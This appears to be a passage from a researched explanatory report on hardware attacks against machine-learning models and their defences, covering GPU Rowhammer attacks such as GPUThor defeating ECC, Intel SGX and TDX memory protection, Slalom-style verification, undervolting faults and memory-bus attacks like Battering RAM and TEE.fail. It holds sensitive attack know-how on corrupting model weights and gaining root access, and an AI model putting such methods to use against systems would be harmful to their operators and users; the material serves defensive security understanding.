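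NVIDIA advised its customers to turn on ECC, which would have corrected all those isolated flips. But on an A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning models by up to 10% and took up memory for the check bits, so many owners had a reason to leave it off. *GPUBreach* (2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

In April 2026, three attacks went beyond damaging a model by changing a card's page tables, the records of which parts of memory each program may use. An attacker who controls those tables can read and write other programs' data, including data in the computer's main memory.

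GDDRHammer gave an attacker access to all of main memory, and GeForge gave root access, meaning full administrator privileges. Both needed the computer's IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach, and according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, it is off by default in BIOS settings. GPUBreach obtained root access even with the IOMMU on.

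Before GPUThor, attacks on graphics cards produced few flips compared with attacks on ordinary memory. The table gives the flip rates that Lin and colleagues list for the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | A model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% |
| GeForge, April 2026 | 18 | Root access, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach, April 2026 | 45 | Root access, IOMMU on |
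| GDDRHammer, April 2026 | 758 | Access to all main memory, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | 114,488 | Root access with ECC on |

### How GPUThor got past ECC

GPUThor defeats ECC mainly by producing far more flips. If flips land independently, a block of memory with N words and n flips contains about

n² / (2N)

words with two flips. An A6000 has 48 gigabytes of memory, or about 3.2 billion 16-byte words. At GPUHammer's rate, the whole card would have fewer than 800 flips, and the chance that any two shared a word would be about 1 in 11,000. GPUThor raised the flip rate about 7,000-fold. Because the formula squares the number of flips, the expected number of double errors rose about 50 million-fold.

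Lin and colleagues tested four sections of memory, called banks, on each of four NVIDIA Ampere cards: the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they found 387 words with two flips and two words with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the words with two flips and both of those with three. The formula predicts about 265 words with two flips for the A5000's four banks, close to the 306 found. With enough flips, some fell in the same word by chance, so the researchers did not need to aim them.

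ECC would still have corrected more than 99% of the roughly 189,000 flips in the sixteen banks, because each was the only flip in its word. To change a particular weight without ECC detecting it, an attacker needs three flips in the word that holds it, and the researchers found only two words with three flips in any of the banks. Turning on ECC should therefore stop most attempts to flip chosen weights directly, even with GPUThor.

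But an attacker can do other damage. Lin and colleagues turned on ECC on their own A6000, the only card on which they could test it, and caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one an hour on average. Each error stops all running programs and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. At the next reset, the card also replaces the affected row with a spare. After nine errors in one bank, the card marks itself as defective, which the researchers could cause within 18 hours.

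The researchers also obtained root access with ECC on. One method used a triple error that ECC did not detect. It worked even with the IOMMU on, but such an error appeared only once in the tests. The other method used double errors and needed the IOMMU to be off. The card detects double errors but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running program, which can use the corrupted data in that time. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

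The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC on. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on, so the paper shows only that GPUThor causes double and triple errors on them, which ECC would have had to handle. The A6000 experiment also assumed that the attacker was the card's only user. It is strong evidence that an ordinary program can take over the computer it runs on, but weaker evidence about attacks on a card shared by several customers.

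### NVIDIA's advice since August

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the researchers published their paper. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing capacity for research, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but now says customers should not treat it as complete protection. A driver update alone cannot fix the problem either. NVIDIA also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. For systems that need more assurance, it recommends its data-centre products.

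According to the notice, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the card to the rest of the computer. The experiments suggest that it limits the route rather than blocking it, since the IOMMU stopped the method that relied on common double errors but not the one that relied on a rare triple error.

Monitoring corrected errors should help detect an attack, which on the A5000 would cause roughly 300 correctable errors for every double error. But Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising, so an administrator would need to spot a sudden rise before then. The card also replaces rows only after errors it has detected, so an undetected triple error would not show up in its record of replaced rows.

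The advice matters more with each month, since The Next Web expects the attack code to become public on 15 November.

### Cards with other kinds of memory

GPUThor produced no flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30, when Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte on each. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA also knows of no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested with the same attack. These types of memory may resist Rowhammer better, or a different attack may be able to flip their bits.

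The A10 uses GDDR6, like the four vulnerable cards, but showed no flips, so memory type alone does not predict whether a card will show them. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers behind the April attacks tested 25 GDDR6 cards and found most of them vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

Data-centre cards matter most for large models. The A100 and later server cards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program it affects, which makes it harder for an attacker to crash everyone's work. But according to Lin and colleagues, these cards still use ECC that three flips can mislead. If an attacker could produce triple errors on an A100, the silent route to root access should work there too, but nobody has shown such errors on that card. The closest evidence comes from the A30, a data-centre card with HBM2 memory, on which GPUThor produced no flips.

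### What root access means for the other defences

The attacks that gave root access flipped bits in page tables, not in a model. A developer could therefore train a network to withstand thousands of flipped weights and still lose control of the vulnerable card it runs on.

An attacker with root access has the same powers as a malicious operator and can overwrite ordinary memory without flipping bits one by one, so the number of flips a model withstands no longer matters. The attacker can also replace the saved model on disk, so that restarting the computer loads the altered version.

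Defences that depend on a secret or a trusted program also fail against an attacker with root access, who can read where ObfusBFA has moved the vulnerable bits or find the honey neurons that NeuroPots monitors. The attacker can also turn off a program that checks the weights, or replace its stored checksums. Even memory that never flips a bit would not help, because it would store whatever values the attacker writes.

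A defender can limit the damage by keeping a fingerprint of the model on another machine and checking the saved file against it there. This check would reveal a replaced file but not a change made only in memory. To protect a running model from someone with root access, the hardware has to prevent even the operating system from accessing its weights.

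## What does Intel SGX do when a stored bit flips, and can a model run inside it?

Intel SGX prevents all other software, including the operating system, from accessing a program's code and data. It does not stop memory cells from losing charge, so Rowhammer can still flip the program's stored bits. Early SGX processors detect the flip and lock up the whole machine. The server processors that replaced them normally let the program keep running with corrupted data, although some recent ones can detect the flip if the operator turns on an extra check.

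### What an enclave keeps out

A program that uses SGX puts its sensitive code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor blocks all other software from accessing. On early processors, an outside program that reads this region receives only 1 bits, and its writes have no effect. The processor enforces this restriction at every memory access, so root privileges alone are not enough to bypass it.

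Encryption protects enclave data that leaves the processor. All the enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, and only the access rules keep one enclave out of another's data (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*). In the original design, only the inside of the processor package counts as safe, and an attacker may read or alter anything in the memory chips (Gueron, 2016, *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*). The processor therefore encrypts enclave data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back.

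A customer who rents a server also needs evidence that the right program is running in a real enclave, which attestation provides. The processor computes a fingerprint of the enclave's contents as they load, and a special enclave signs the fingerprint with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then sends the key that decrypts the model.

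The fingerprint describes the enclave as it was at the start. If a bit flips later, a new attestation would still show the same fingerprint. The fingerprint also leaves out any weights the program loads after starting, so the program has to check those itself.

### One flipped bit, sixteen corrupted weights

Current server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a standard method that works on 16-byte blocks. According to a technical paper by Intel (2026), four blocks make up a cache line, the 64-byte unit in which the processor reads memory. Because the encryption mixes all the bits within a block, if one encrypted bit flips, about half of the block's 128 bits are wrong after decryption.

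A block holds sixteen 8-bit weights. In ordinary memory, an attacker can flip one bit to change a weight from 0.05 to −1.23 without changing its neighbours. In encrypted memory, the same flip replaces all sixteen weights with effectively random integers between −128 and 127. The attacker can still choose which block to hit but cannot control the new values.

This should stop attacks that need precision. OneFlip, for example, may have to raise one 32-bit weight from 0.75 to 1.5. A random 32-bit pattern comes within 10% of 1.5 only about once in 1,700 attempts, and the other three weights in the block would be random too.

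Encryption does much less against an attacker who only wants to ruin the model. Suppose the sixteen weights all belong to one unit, every input equals 0.5, and the scale is 0.01. A random integer typically differs from a small weight by about 74 steps. The sixteen errors partly cancel, but together they come to about 296 steps, which changes the unit's sum by about 1.5, compared with 0.64 for flipping the top bit of one weight in unencrypted memory.

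The damage is worse for floating-point values. In ordinary memory, a flip makes a small 32-bit weight enormous only if it hits the top exponent bit, one of its 32 bits. In encrypted memory, a flip anywhere in a block gives all four values random exponents, with a 92% chance that at least one value ends up larger than 1,000 or is no longer a valid number. For a block of eight bfloat16 values, the chance is over 99%. Without an integrity check, encryption therefore means this attacker doesn't have to find the right bit. The same applies to any block of high-precision tensors in a quantized model.

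Servers usually have ECC as well. Because the memory controller corrects errors before it decrypts the data, the attacker has to get past ECC first.

### Why the first SGX processors needed more than encryption

The first SGX processors used counter mode, a form of encryption that changes bits individually rather than scrambling whole blocks. The processor generates a secret pattern, the pad, and inverts each data bit where the pad has a 1. If the weight 5 is 00000101 and the pad is 10110010, memory holds 10110111. Flipping the top stored bit gives 00110111, and removing the pad gives 10000101, or −123, the same result as flipping that bit in unencrypted memory.

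In *Integrity Protection for Encrypted DNN Inference*, Santriaji, Algary and colleagues (2023) tested how a single flipped bit affects a digit classifier with 34,720 weights stored as 32-bit floats. They flipped one bit at a chosen position in a random weight and repeated the test at least 1,000 times. Flipping the top exponent bit could reduce accuracy from 98% to 16.5%. Only four of the 32 bit positions could bring accuracy below 80%.

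The same study also covers a different kind of encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Flipping one bit in an image encrypted this way produced many wrong bits after decryption. A ResNet-18 then classified only about 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, no better than guessing, and training the network to resist altered inputs did not help. The flips were in the inputs, not the weights, but the results suggest that robust training helps little once decryption has spread an error.

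To detect a change, the processor has to store a tag for each cache line in addition to the encrypted data. The tag is a short code that depends on the data, its address and a secret key. When the processor reads the line, it computes the tag again and compares it with the stored one. A random change would pass a 28-bit tag check about once in 270 million cases.

Tags alone do not stop replay, in which an attacker puts back an old line together with its old tag. The first SGX processors prevent this by giving each line a counter that goes up with every write and including the counter in the tag. The counters are also stored in memory, so the processor protects them with further tags and counters. These form an integrity tree whose top level stays on the chip, where nobody can replace it.

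Rowhammer flips scattered bits and cannot restore an old memory line with its matching tag, so integrity tags without an integrity tree should be enough to detect it. Replay also achieves little against a model that never changes, because an old copy of its weights is the same as the current one. Replay matters more for models that receive updates and for the user data in the enclave.

### Which processors still check

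Intel removed the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Johnson and colleagues, who work at Intel, describe the decision as a trade-off between performance and security. The tree took up memory, and reading its levels slowed programs down. In the existing design, each extra level multiplied the memory the tree could cover by eight, so going from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes would have taken four more levels.

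These servers replace the tree with one marker bit per cache line, stored in the spare space of the ECC memory. The bit records whether an enclave or other software last wrote the line. If the operating system overwrites enclave data, the enclave's next read returns a fixed value and an error, and the processor disables SGX. This detects a malicious operator who overwrites weights through ordinary memory accesses. But a Rowhammer flip should leave the marker unchanged because it is not a write, so the processor would decrypt the damaged block and use it.

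An optional mode adds a tag to each line. Intel's technical paper gives the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. The tag takes space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so the mode needs no extra memory but leaves the server less able to correct natural errors. Intel claims enhanced protection against Rowhammer for this mode but not for the standard one. Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with P-cores, the faster of two core types.

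| Version of SGX | Processors | Protected memory | Result of a flip that ECC does not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with integrity tree | Intel Core, up to the 10th generation | 128 to 256 megabytes | The processor detects it and locks up |
| Scalable | Xeon Scalable from the third generation | Up to 512 gigabytes per processor | Sixteen bytes change, with no warning |
| Scalable with integrity | Fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 with P-cores, if the mode is on | Depends on the model, up to 512 gigabytes per processor | The processor detects it and marks the data as invalid |

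On a support page reviewed in June 2026, Intel describes SGX memory as "integrity-protected" even after the switch to AES-XTS. That is true against software that writes to memory in the normal way, but the wording can mislead. In their comparison of the two designs, Johnson and colleagues list no integrity protection against hardware attacks for the AES-XTS design.

A customer can find out which version a server has, because the certificate used in attestation records it. Fortanix, a security company, distinguishes all three versions in its open-source software for checking these certificates, and gives Microsoft's Azure DC v3 servers as an example of the version that protects only confidentiality. A developer worried about bit flips could refuse to send the model's key to such a server.

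SGX is now a server product. *SecScale* (2024), a paper on a faster integrity check, reports that Intel withdrew SGX from its consumer processors in the 11th and 12th generations. Intel's list of supported processors, as of November 2024, contains only Xeon models, including the small Xeon E series, which has at most 512 megabytes of protected memory. That limit suggests that Xeon E still uses the tree, but the list does not give the protection method. According to its 2026 support page, Intel still supports SGX on its newest server processors, Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+.

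### SGX-Bomb and the price of stopping

Rowhammer lets software corrupt enclave memory without physical access, which breaks the assumption behind locking the machine. *SGX-Bomb* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2017) showed that an unprivileged program could flip bits in its own enclave and so make the processor lock up. The machine stopped responding entirely and had to be switched off and on again.

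On a desktop computer with one 8-gigabyte DDR4 module, the fastest lock-up took 283 seconds at the normal refresh interval of 64 milliseconds. To imitate weaker memory, the researchers refreshed the rows less often, and the shortest time fell to 30 seconds at 128 milliseconds and one second at 503 milliseconds. These are the shortest times on a single machine, and the time varied between attempts.

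The attack affects everyone on the server, including customers who do not use SGX. The cloud provider cannot inspect the attacker's program before it runs, because enclaves are designed to hide their contents from the provider. An attacker who wants to interrupt a model's service can flip any bit in any enclave on the server, so making the model resistant to flips does not prevent the interruption.

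The newer integrity mode returns a fixed pattern and marks the data as invalid instead of locking the memory controller. This may limit the interruption to the program that reads the data. The interruption can be wider with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine instead of one program. A small trusted module manages all the virtual machines that TDX protects on a server. If that module reads invalid data, the processor shuts down the protected mode that all of them depend on.

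A developer whose server has no integrity mode can add a check in software. Santriaji and colleagues store a hash of the whole network and one for each layer. When the network's hash no longer matches, the program compares the layer hashes to find the damaged layer, then restores it from a clean copy. They report that this detected every change. Running the check inside an enclave would prevent the operating system from altering the stored hashes or skipping the comparison, a protection that many software checks depend on. The program could still use a damaged weight between checks.

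### Can a model fit?

Model size was the main obstacle on the original SGX processors. An 8-bit ResNet-18 takes up about 12 megabytes, which fits easily in 128 megabytes of enclave memory. Llama 2-7B needs about 7 gigabytes with 8-bit weights, more than 25 times the largest enclave memory on those processors. A program could exceed the limit, but the system then had to keep moving encrypted pages between protected and ordinary memory.

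The integrity tree's checks could make even a program that used little memory take 1.8 times as long to run, and larger programs more than five times as long. Without the tree, most of that slowdown disappears. Johnson and colleagues describe what remains as a small encryption delay on each memory access.

Large language models now run inside enclaves. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters under SGX and TDX. Protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. These figures compare protected and unprotected runs on the same kind of processor, so they do not measure the slowdown relative to a graphics card.

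That difference can be large, because SGX protects only the main processor. Reading the 7 gigabytes of an 8-bit Llama 2-7B takes at least 23 milliseconds per token on a server processor that reads 300 gigabytes per second, and 3.5 milliseconds on a graphics card that reads 2,000. The card cannot read enclave memory, so any weights it uses have to leave the enclave.

### Slalom: letting an untrusted card do the multiplication

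Checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used this fact in *Slalom*, a system in which an enclave controls the model, sends the matrix multiplications to an untrusted graphics card, and checks the results.

Suppose the card has to multiply two matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C. To verify that C = AB, the enclave chooses a random vector r and compares

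A × (B × r) with C × r

If C is correct, the two results are always equal. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes three million.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (2, 3), B × r is (28, 38), and A × (B × r) and C × r are both (104, 236). If the card returned 20 where it should have returned 19, C × r would be (106, 236), and the enclave would reject the result.

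A wrong answer can pass the check only by chance. If C is wrong, at least one row of C − AB contains a nonzero number. Multiplying that row by r gives zero only if one entry of r has the exact value that cancels the rest. If the enclave draws each entry from a million possible values, the chance of this is at most one in a million. Checking again with a second random vector reduces the chance to at most one in a trillion. The enclave must keep r hidden from the card, because a malicious operator who knew r could construct a wrong answer that passes.

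In a neural network, A holds the activations and B holds the weights. The weights do not change between inputs, so the enclave can compute B × r once, before the model goes into service. For a layer with a million weights, it then needs only r and the 1,000 numbers in that result to check every later product. The comparison requires exact arithmetic, because floating-point rounding could make a correct answer look wrong. Slalom therefore converts inputs and weights to whole numbers.

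#### What the check catches

If the enclave computed B × r from the true weights, the check catches almost any flip in the card's copy that changes the result, regardless of which bit flipped or whether the attacker knew about the defence. It misses a flipped weight that multiplies an activation of zero, but such a flip does not change that answer. The check also covers damage to the card's code, and it should hold against an attacker with root access, who can rewrite the weights on the card but cannot reach the enclave.

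The high-precision tensors are also better protected than usual, because the enclave adds the biases and applies the activation functions itself. The biases that CoarseHammer targets therefore never have to be on the card.

Slalom cannot detect weights that were already wrong when the enclave read them. If someone altered the model file before then, the enclave and the card will both use the altered weights, and the check will pass on a wrong answer. The developer therefore has to check the file against a trusted fingerprint first. Slalom also detects errors without correcting them, so after a failed check the enclave has to compute the product itself, or stop and have the card load the weights again.

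On server processors without the integrity mode, a flip could corrupt numbers stored in the enclave. Damage to the stored B × r would make the matrix check reject correct answers, which interrupts the service but is unlikely to make the check accept a wrong answer. Damage to the biases is more serious because the matrix check does not cover them.

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom with VGG16, MobileNet and several versions of ResNet. Slalom processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as an enclave running the whole network, or 4 to 11 times as fast when it also hid the inputs from the graphics card. Those comparisons used the original, slower kind of enclave.

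This method would suit language models less well. The activations have to return to the enclave between matrix products, and Llama 2-7B has 32 layers with at least four successive rounds of products in each. Every new token would therefore need at least 128 exchanges between the card and the enclave. Some products also multiply activations by other activations, so the enclave cannot prepare for them and has to do the full check.

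### Putting only some layers inside

A simpler arrangement runs a few layers in the enclave and the rest on an ordinary processor or graphics card. Researchers first proposed this to protect privacy, and the choice of layers reflects that aim. A layer may be worth hiding because it reveals something about the training data, even if an attacker could do just as much damage by tampering with other layers.

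Every layer left outside the enclave remains a target for bit flips. When Rakin and colleagues assumed a perfectly protected last layer, their attacks still succeeded with fewer than 30 additional flips. Slalom avoids this weakness because the enclave checks the computations done outside it.

An enclave can also hold only the clean copy and the detector, as NeuroPots suggests, while the model runs elsewhere at full speed. This works against a tenant who uses Rowhammer, because the operating system is uncompromised and still gives the detector the weights the model is using. But a malicious operator could give the detector an intact copy and run the model from an altered one. Slalom withstands this because it checks the results that the model uses.

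### Confidential computing on graphics cards

Some graphics cards now have their own trusted execution environment. NVIDIA introduced this feature with the H100, a data-centre card. It works with a protected virtual machine, such as one that uses Intel TDX, not with an SGX enclave. The card proves its identity and software version through attestation. The virtual machine and the card then encrypt everything they send each other, and the card blocks outside access to its memory.

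The H100 does not encrypt that memory. NVIDIA relies on the memory being hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor. The card uses ECC for stored data but has no cryptographic tags like those of Intel's integrity mode. If a pattern of flips got past the ECC, each flip would change only the bit it hit, as in any other graphics card, because the data is unencrypted. The attacker would therefore keep the precision that AES-XTS takes away.

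The main protection against Rowhammer is that other customers cannot easily run programs on the card. If the provider assigns the whole card to one protected virtual machine, an attacker needs to run code inside that machine. GPUThor's failure to flip bits on the A30 is only weak evidence about the H100, which uses a newer kind of memory.

Chrapek and colleagues found that the protection reduced the throughput of language models on the H100 by only 4% to 8%, and the loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. Most of the work takes place inside the card, where the data is not encrypted, so the slowdown comes mainly from encrypting the data that enters and leaves it. A model spread over several cards also sends data between them. NVIDIA says its next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links too and runs nearly as fast as it does without protection.

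For a developer with a large language model, this is far more practical than SGX. It protects the weights from software run by a malicious operator or by an intruder with root access to the host. But it adds no new check on whether the stored weights are still correct.

### Has anyone attacked a model inside an enclave?

No one seems to have published an experiment that flips a neural network's bits inside a working enclave. Jang and colleagues flipped bits in a real enclave that contained no model. Santriaji and colleagues damaged a real model but simulated the encrypted memory, and their counter-mode results do not apply to the AES-XTS encryption on current servers.

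On servers without the integrity mode, one flipped bit in an encrypted block leaves about 64 wrong bits after decryption. Most of the quantized classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested in ordinary memory withstood that many random flips, so a single scrambled block of 8-bit weights would probably do little harm to such models. This prediction is rough, and the block's errors would be concentrated in sixteen neighbouring weights instead of spread over the network.

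The high-precision tensors are probably the weak point again. When CoarseHammer flips random bits in them, many must be low-order bits that have little effect. In encrypted memory, every flip would replace four 32-bit values with random ones, so an attacker who got past the ECC might need fewer flips than on an unprotected machine. Researchers could test this without an enclave by replacing 16-byte blocks of a model with random bytes and measuring its accuracy.

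## What can still corrupt a model that runs in an enclave?

An enclave keeps other software from writing to the model's memory, and some versions of SGX also detect flipped bits in that memory. Neither protection covers the model file before the enclave reads it, or errors inside the processor. On many servers, a person who can open the machine can also bypass the memory protection.

### A model altered before it loads

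Attestation does not cover weights that a program loads after it starts, so a malicious operator can edit the model file without flipping any bits in memory. The program would then run the altered model, and the attestation report would still be genuine because the program itself is unchanged.

A digital signature prevents this. The developer computes a hash of the model file and signs the hash with a private key. The enclave's code contains the matching public key, so attestation covers that key too. After reading the file, the enclave recomputes the hash and refuses to run the model if the signature does not match.

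Authenticated encryption also keeps the weights secret. The developer encrypts the weight file and adds a tag that depends on a secret key and every byte of the file. The developer sends the key to the enclave only after attestation. If anyone has changed the file, the tag check fails. Encryption alone would not detect the change, because an altered file would still decrypt, but to different weights.

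The enclave has to check the model after copying it into its own memory, since an operator could swap a file on disk between the check and the loading. The signature or tag should also cover the scales, biases and normalization weights, along with any settings that affect the answers. An old version of the model still has a valid signature, so the developer should include a version number and withhold the key for outdated versions.

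*Faulty Point Unit* (Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2022) describes a service in which the provider trains the model on a trusted machine and sends it directly into the enclave. The operator then has no readable file to edit, as long as the provider checks the attestation first and encrypts the connection. Neither signing a model nor sending it this way helps if the model was already corrupt, for example because a bit flipped late in training.

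### Wrong results from a low voltage

A processor needs a certain voltage to run at a given speed. If the voltage is slightly too low, most instructions still work but some give wrong results. *Plundervolt*, by Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, showed that someone with root access could lower the voltage from software while an enclave was running. Multiplications in the enclave then returned products with flipped bits, while additions and subtractions stayed correct. The researchers suggest that multiplication is more fragile because its signals pass through more circuitry.

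SGX's memory checks do not detect errors that the processor makes before it stores a result. The processor encrypts the wrong number and computes a valid tag for it.

All nine SGX processors that Murdock and colleagues tested were vulnerable. Intel (2019) lists sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors and four families of small Xeon processors as affected.

The researchers used the faults to recover cryptographic keys and to cause memory errors in correct programs, but they did not attack a neural network. Running a network involves many multiplications, so an attacker would have many chances to cause a fault. However, a wrong product normally affects one answer and leaves the stored weights intact, so the attacker would have to keep causing faults. Random errors may also do little harm. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) describes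 classifiers deliberately run at low voltage. The resulting errors often changed the answers on adversarial images but much less often caused mistakes on ordinary ones.

A fault in an address could do more damage. Programs often use multiplication to calculate the address of an array entry, and Murdock and colleagues used an incorrect product to make an enclave access memory outside its protected region. If the array held weights, the enclave might read values the operator had placed there, though nobody seems to have tried this with a model.

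Intel fixed this with a BIOS update that turns off software control of the voltage and a processor update that makes attestation report whether it is off. A customer can therefore refuse to send a model to a machine without the fix. Murdock and colleagues warned that there might be other ways to change the voltage.

Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, found one such route on a server motherboard, the Supermicro X11SSL. They reached the voltage regulator through the board's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. This made the Plundervolt attack possible from software again, despite Intel's update. Supermicro published a security advisory. According to Chen and Oswald, Intel did not find its own server boards vulnerable and did not comment on the effect on SGX.

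A person with physical access can also take over the regulator by connecting to its wiring. Later experiments confirmed that this corrupts enclave computations and that Intel's fix does not stop it.

### Altered floating-point settings

Processors have settings that apply to every floating-point calculation, such as whether to round results up or down. A program can change these settings just before it calls an enclave. If the enclave does not reset them, its calculations use the caller's settings.

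Alder and colleagues found this flaw in the runtimes that developers use to package programs for SGX. All seven runtimes they examined had it until October 2019, when Microsoft partly fixed its own. The attacker needs only an ordinary account that can call the enclave, not root access.

The damage depends on which of the processor's two arithmetic units the program uses. Compilers normally choose the newer one, SSE, for 64-bit programs, and there an attacker can change the rounding but not the precision. On the older one, x87, an attacker can also reduce the precision of each result from 64 significant bits to 24. In one test on x87, the enclave calculated 2.1 × 3.4 as 7.1400003 instead of 7.14.

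The researchers then ran a digit classifier in an enclave and gave it the same 100 MNIST digits under each setting.

| Arithmetic unit | Precision | Rounding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSE (the default) | Fixed | Any | 100% |
| x87 | 64 bits | Any | 100% |
| x87 | 24 bits | To nearest, or up | 4% |
| x87 | 24 bits | Down, or toward zero | 8% |

In the last case, the classifier labelled every digit as a 2, which was correct for eight of them. With the default unit, altered rounding changed the outputs by less than one part in a trillion and never changed the predicted digit.

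The drop to 4% is surprising, because 24 significant bits is the normal precision of a 32-bit float, and networks work well with far less. The cause may be the software around the network. Alder and colleagues ran the classifier in JavaScript, which uses floating-point numbers for almost everything, including positions in arrays. The experiment shows that an ordinary user could ruin this program, but it is weak evidence that neural networks in general are sensitive to the precision setting.

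Intel fixed its runtime by resetting all of these settings whenever a program enters the enclave. The first fixes by Microsoft and Fortanix still let Alder and colleagues make x87 calculations return an invalid value, and both companies then adopted the full reset. Attestation covers the runtime's code, so a customer can check for a fixed version.

### Software attacks on AMD's protected virtual machines

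Large models often run in a protected virtual machine instead of an SGX enclave. Two recent software-based attacks broke AMD's version, SEV-SNP, which is comparable to Intel's TDX.

SEV-SNP uses a table to stop the hypervisor from accessing a protected machine's memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) shows that a single write to this table defeats all of SEV-SNP's guarantees on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. In January 2026, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues presented *StackWarp*, an attack that changes the stack pointer inside a protected machine. A program uses the stack pointer to find its temporary data and the place to continue after finishing a function, so an attacker who controls it can redirect the program.

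Neither attack targeted a neural network, but a program that an attacker can redirect cannot be trusted to run a model correctly. Both attacks come from a host that the customer does not trust, which is the kind of attacker SEV-SNP is meant to stop.

### Attacks through the memory bus

The remaining attacks need physical access to the memory modules or to the bus, the wiring that connects them to the processor. Some make two addresses point to the same memory cells, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an address that the processor does not guard. Others only record the encrypted data as it crosses the bus.

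| Attack | Systems affected | Can the attacker alter data? | Can the attacker forge attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX on third-generation Xeon, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Yes | Yes |
| WireTap, 2025 | SGX on third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 | No, only read some of it | Yes |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 | No, only read some of it | Yes, for SGX and TDX |

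#### BadRAM and Battering RAM

The BadRAM attack needs only brief access to the memory modules. On SEV-SNP, it let the operator's software write to protected memory again and forge attestation reports, according to Wilke, one of the researchers who developed it. SGX and TDX already had countermeasures. On Intel's systems, the attack revealed at most where a program writes, not the data, according to heise online's article *BadRAM*. AMD responded with a firmware update that checks for duplicate addresses at startup.

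Battering RAM gets past that check because it starts redirecting memory addresses only after the machine has started. The researchers built a $50 circuit board that sits between a DDR4 memory module and its slot. According to their talk abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), the board gave them full read and write access to enclave data on Intel's servers. On SEV-SNP, it let them bypass attestation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that the board can also corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

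An attacker with full write access to a model in SGX can set each weight to a chosen value. This is worse than Rowhammer, which can only scramble the encrypted weights. The researchers did not demonstrate the attack on a model.

Intel says its optional integrity mode can add protection against attacks that redirect addresses, but the third-generation Xeon servers on which Battering RAM worked do not have that mode.

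#### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap and TEE.fail record data on the bus without changing it. They work because Intel and AMD servers always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way. An attacker who knows what a program might store can build a dictionary that matches encrypted patterns to their contents.

Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the WireTap equipment at about $1,000. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 with cheaper, second-hand equipment. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on Schneier on Security, notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

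In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's service rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. The integrity mode would not have stopped them from reading the data, because its tags only detect changes.

#### Why the vendors plan no fix

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope for their server products' protections. Intel says its AES-XTS encryption gives limited secrecy and no integrity protection against someone with physical access, and it does not plan to register Battering RAM or WireTap as vulnerabilities. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the later attack of the same name.

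AMD takes the same view. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says AMD plans no fix for an attack in which a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard makes memory addresses overlap. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledges that TEE.fail compromises secrecy but again plans no fix.

The vendors therefore expect customers to trust whoever controls the building. But many customers use these products so that they don't have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues cite networks that accept any computer with a valid attestation report, wherever it is. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the encryption hardware, so existing processors cannot be fixed this way.

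### What an attacker gains by reading

Reading a weight does not change it, so WireTap and TEE.fail do not corrupt a model directly. A dictionary would also be a poor way to steal weights, because even if each 8-bit weight had only 20 likely values, a block of sixteen weights would have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations.

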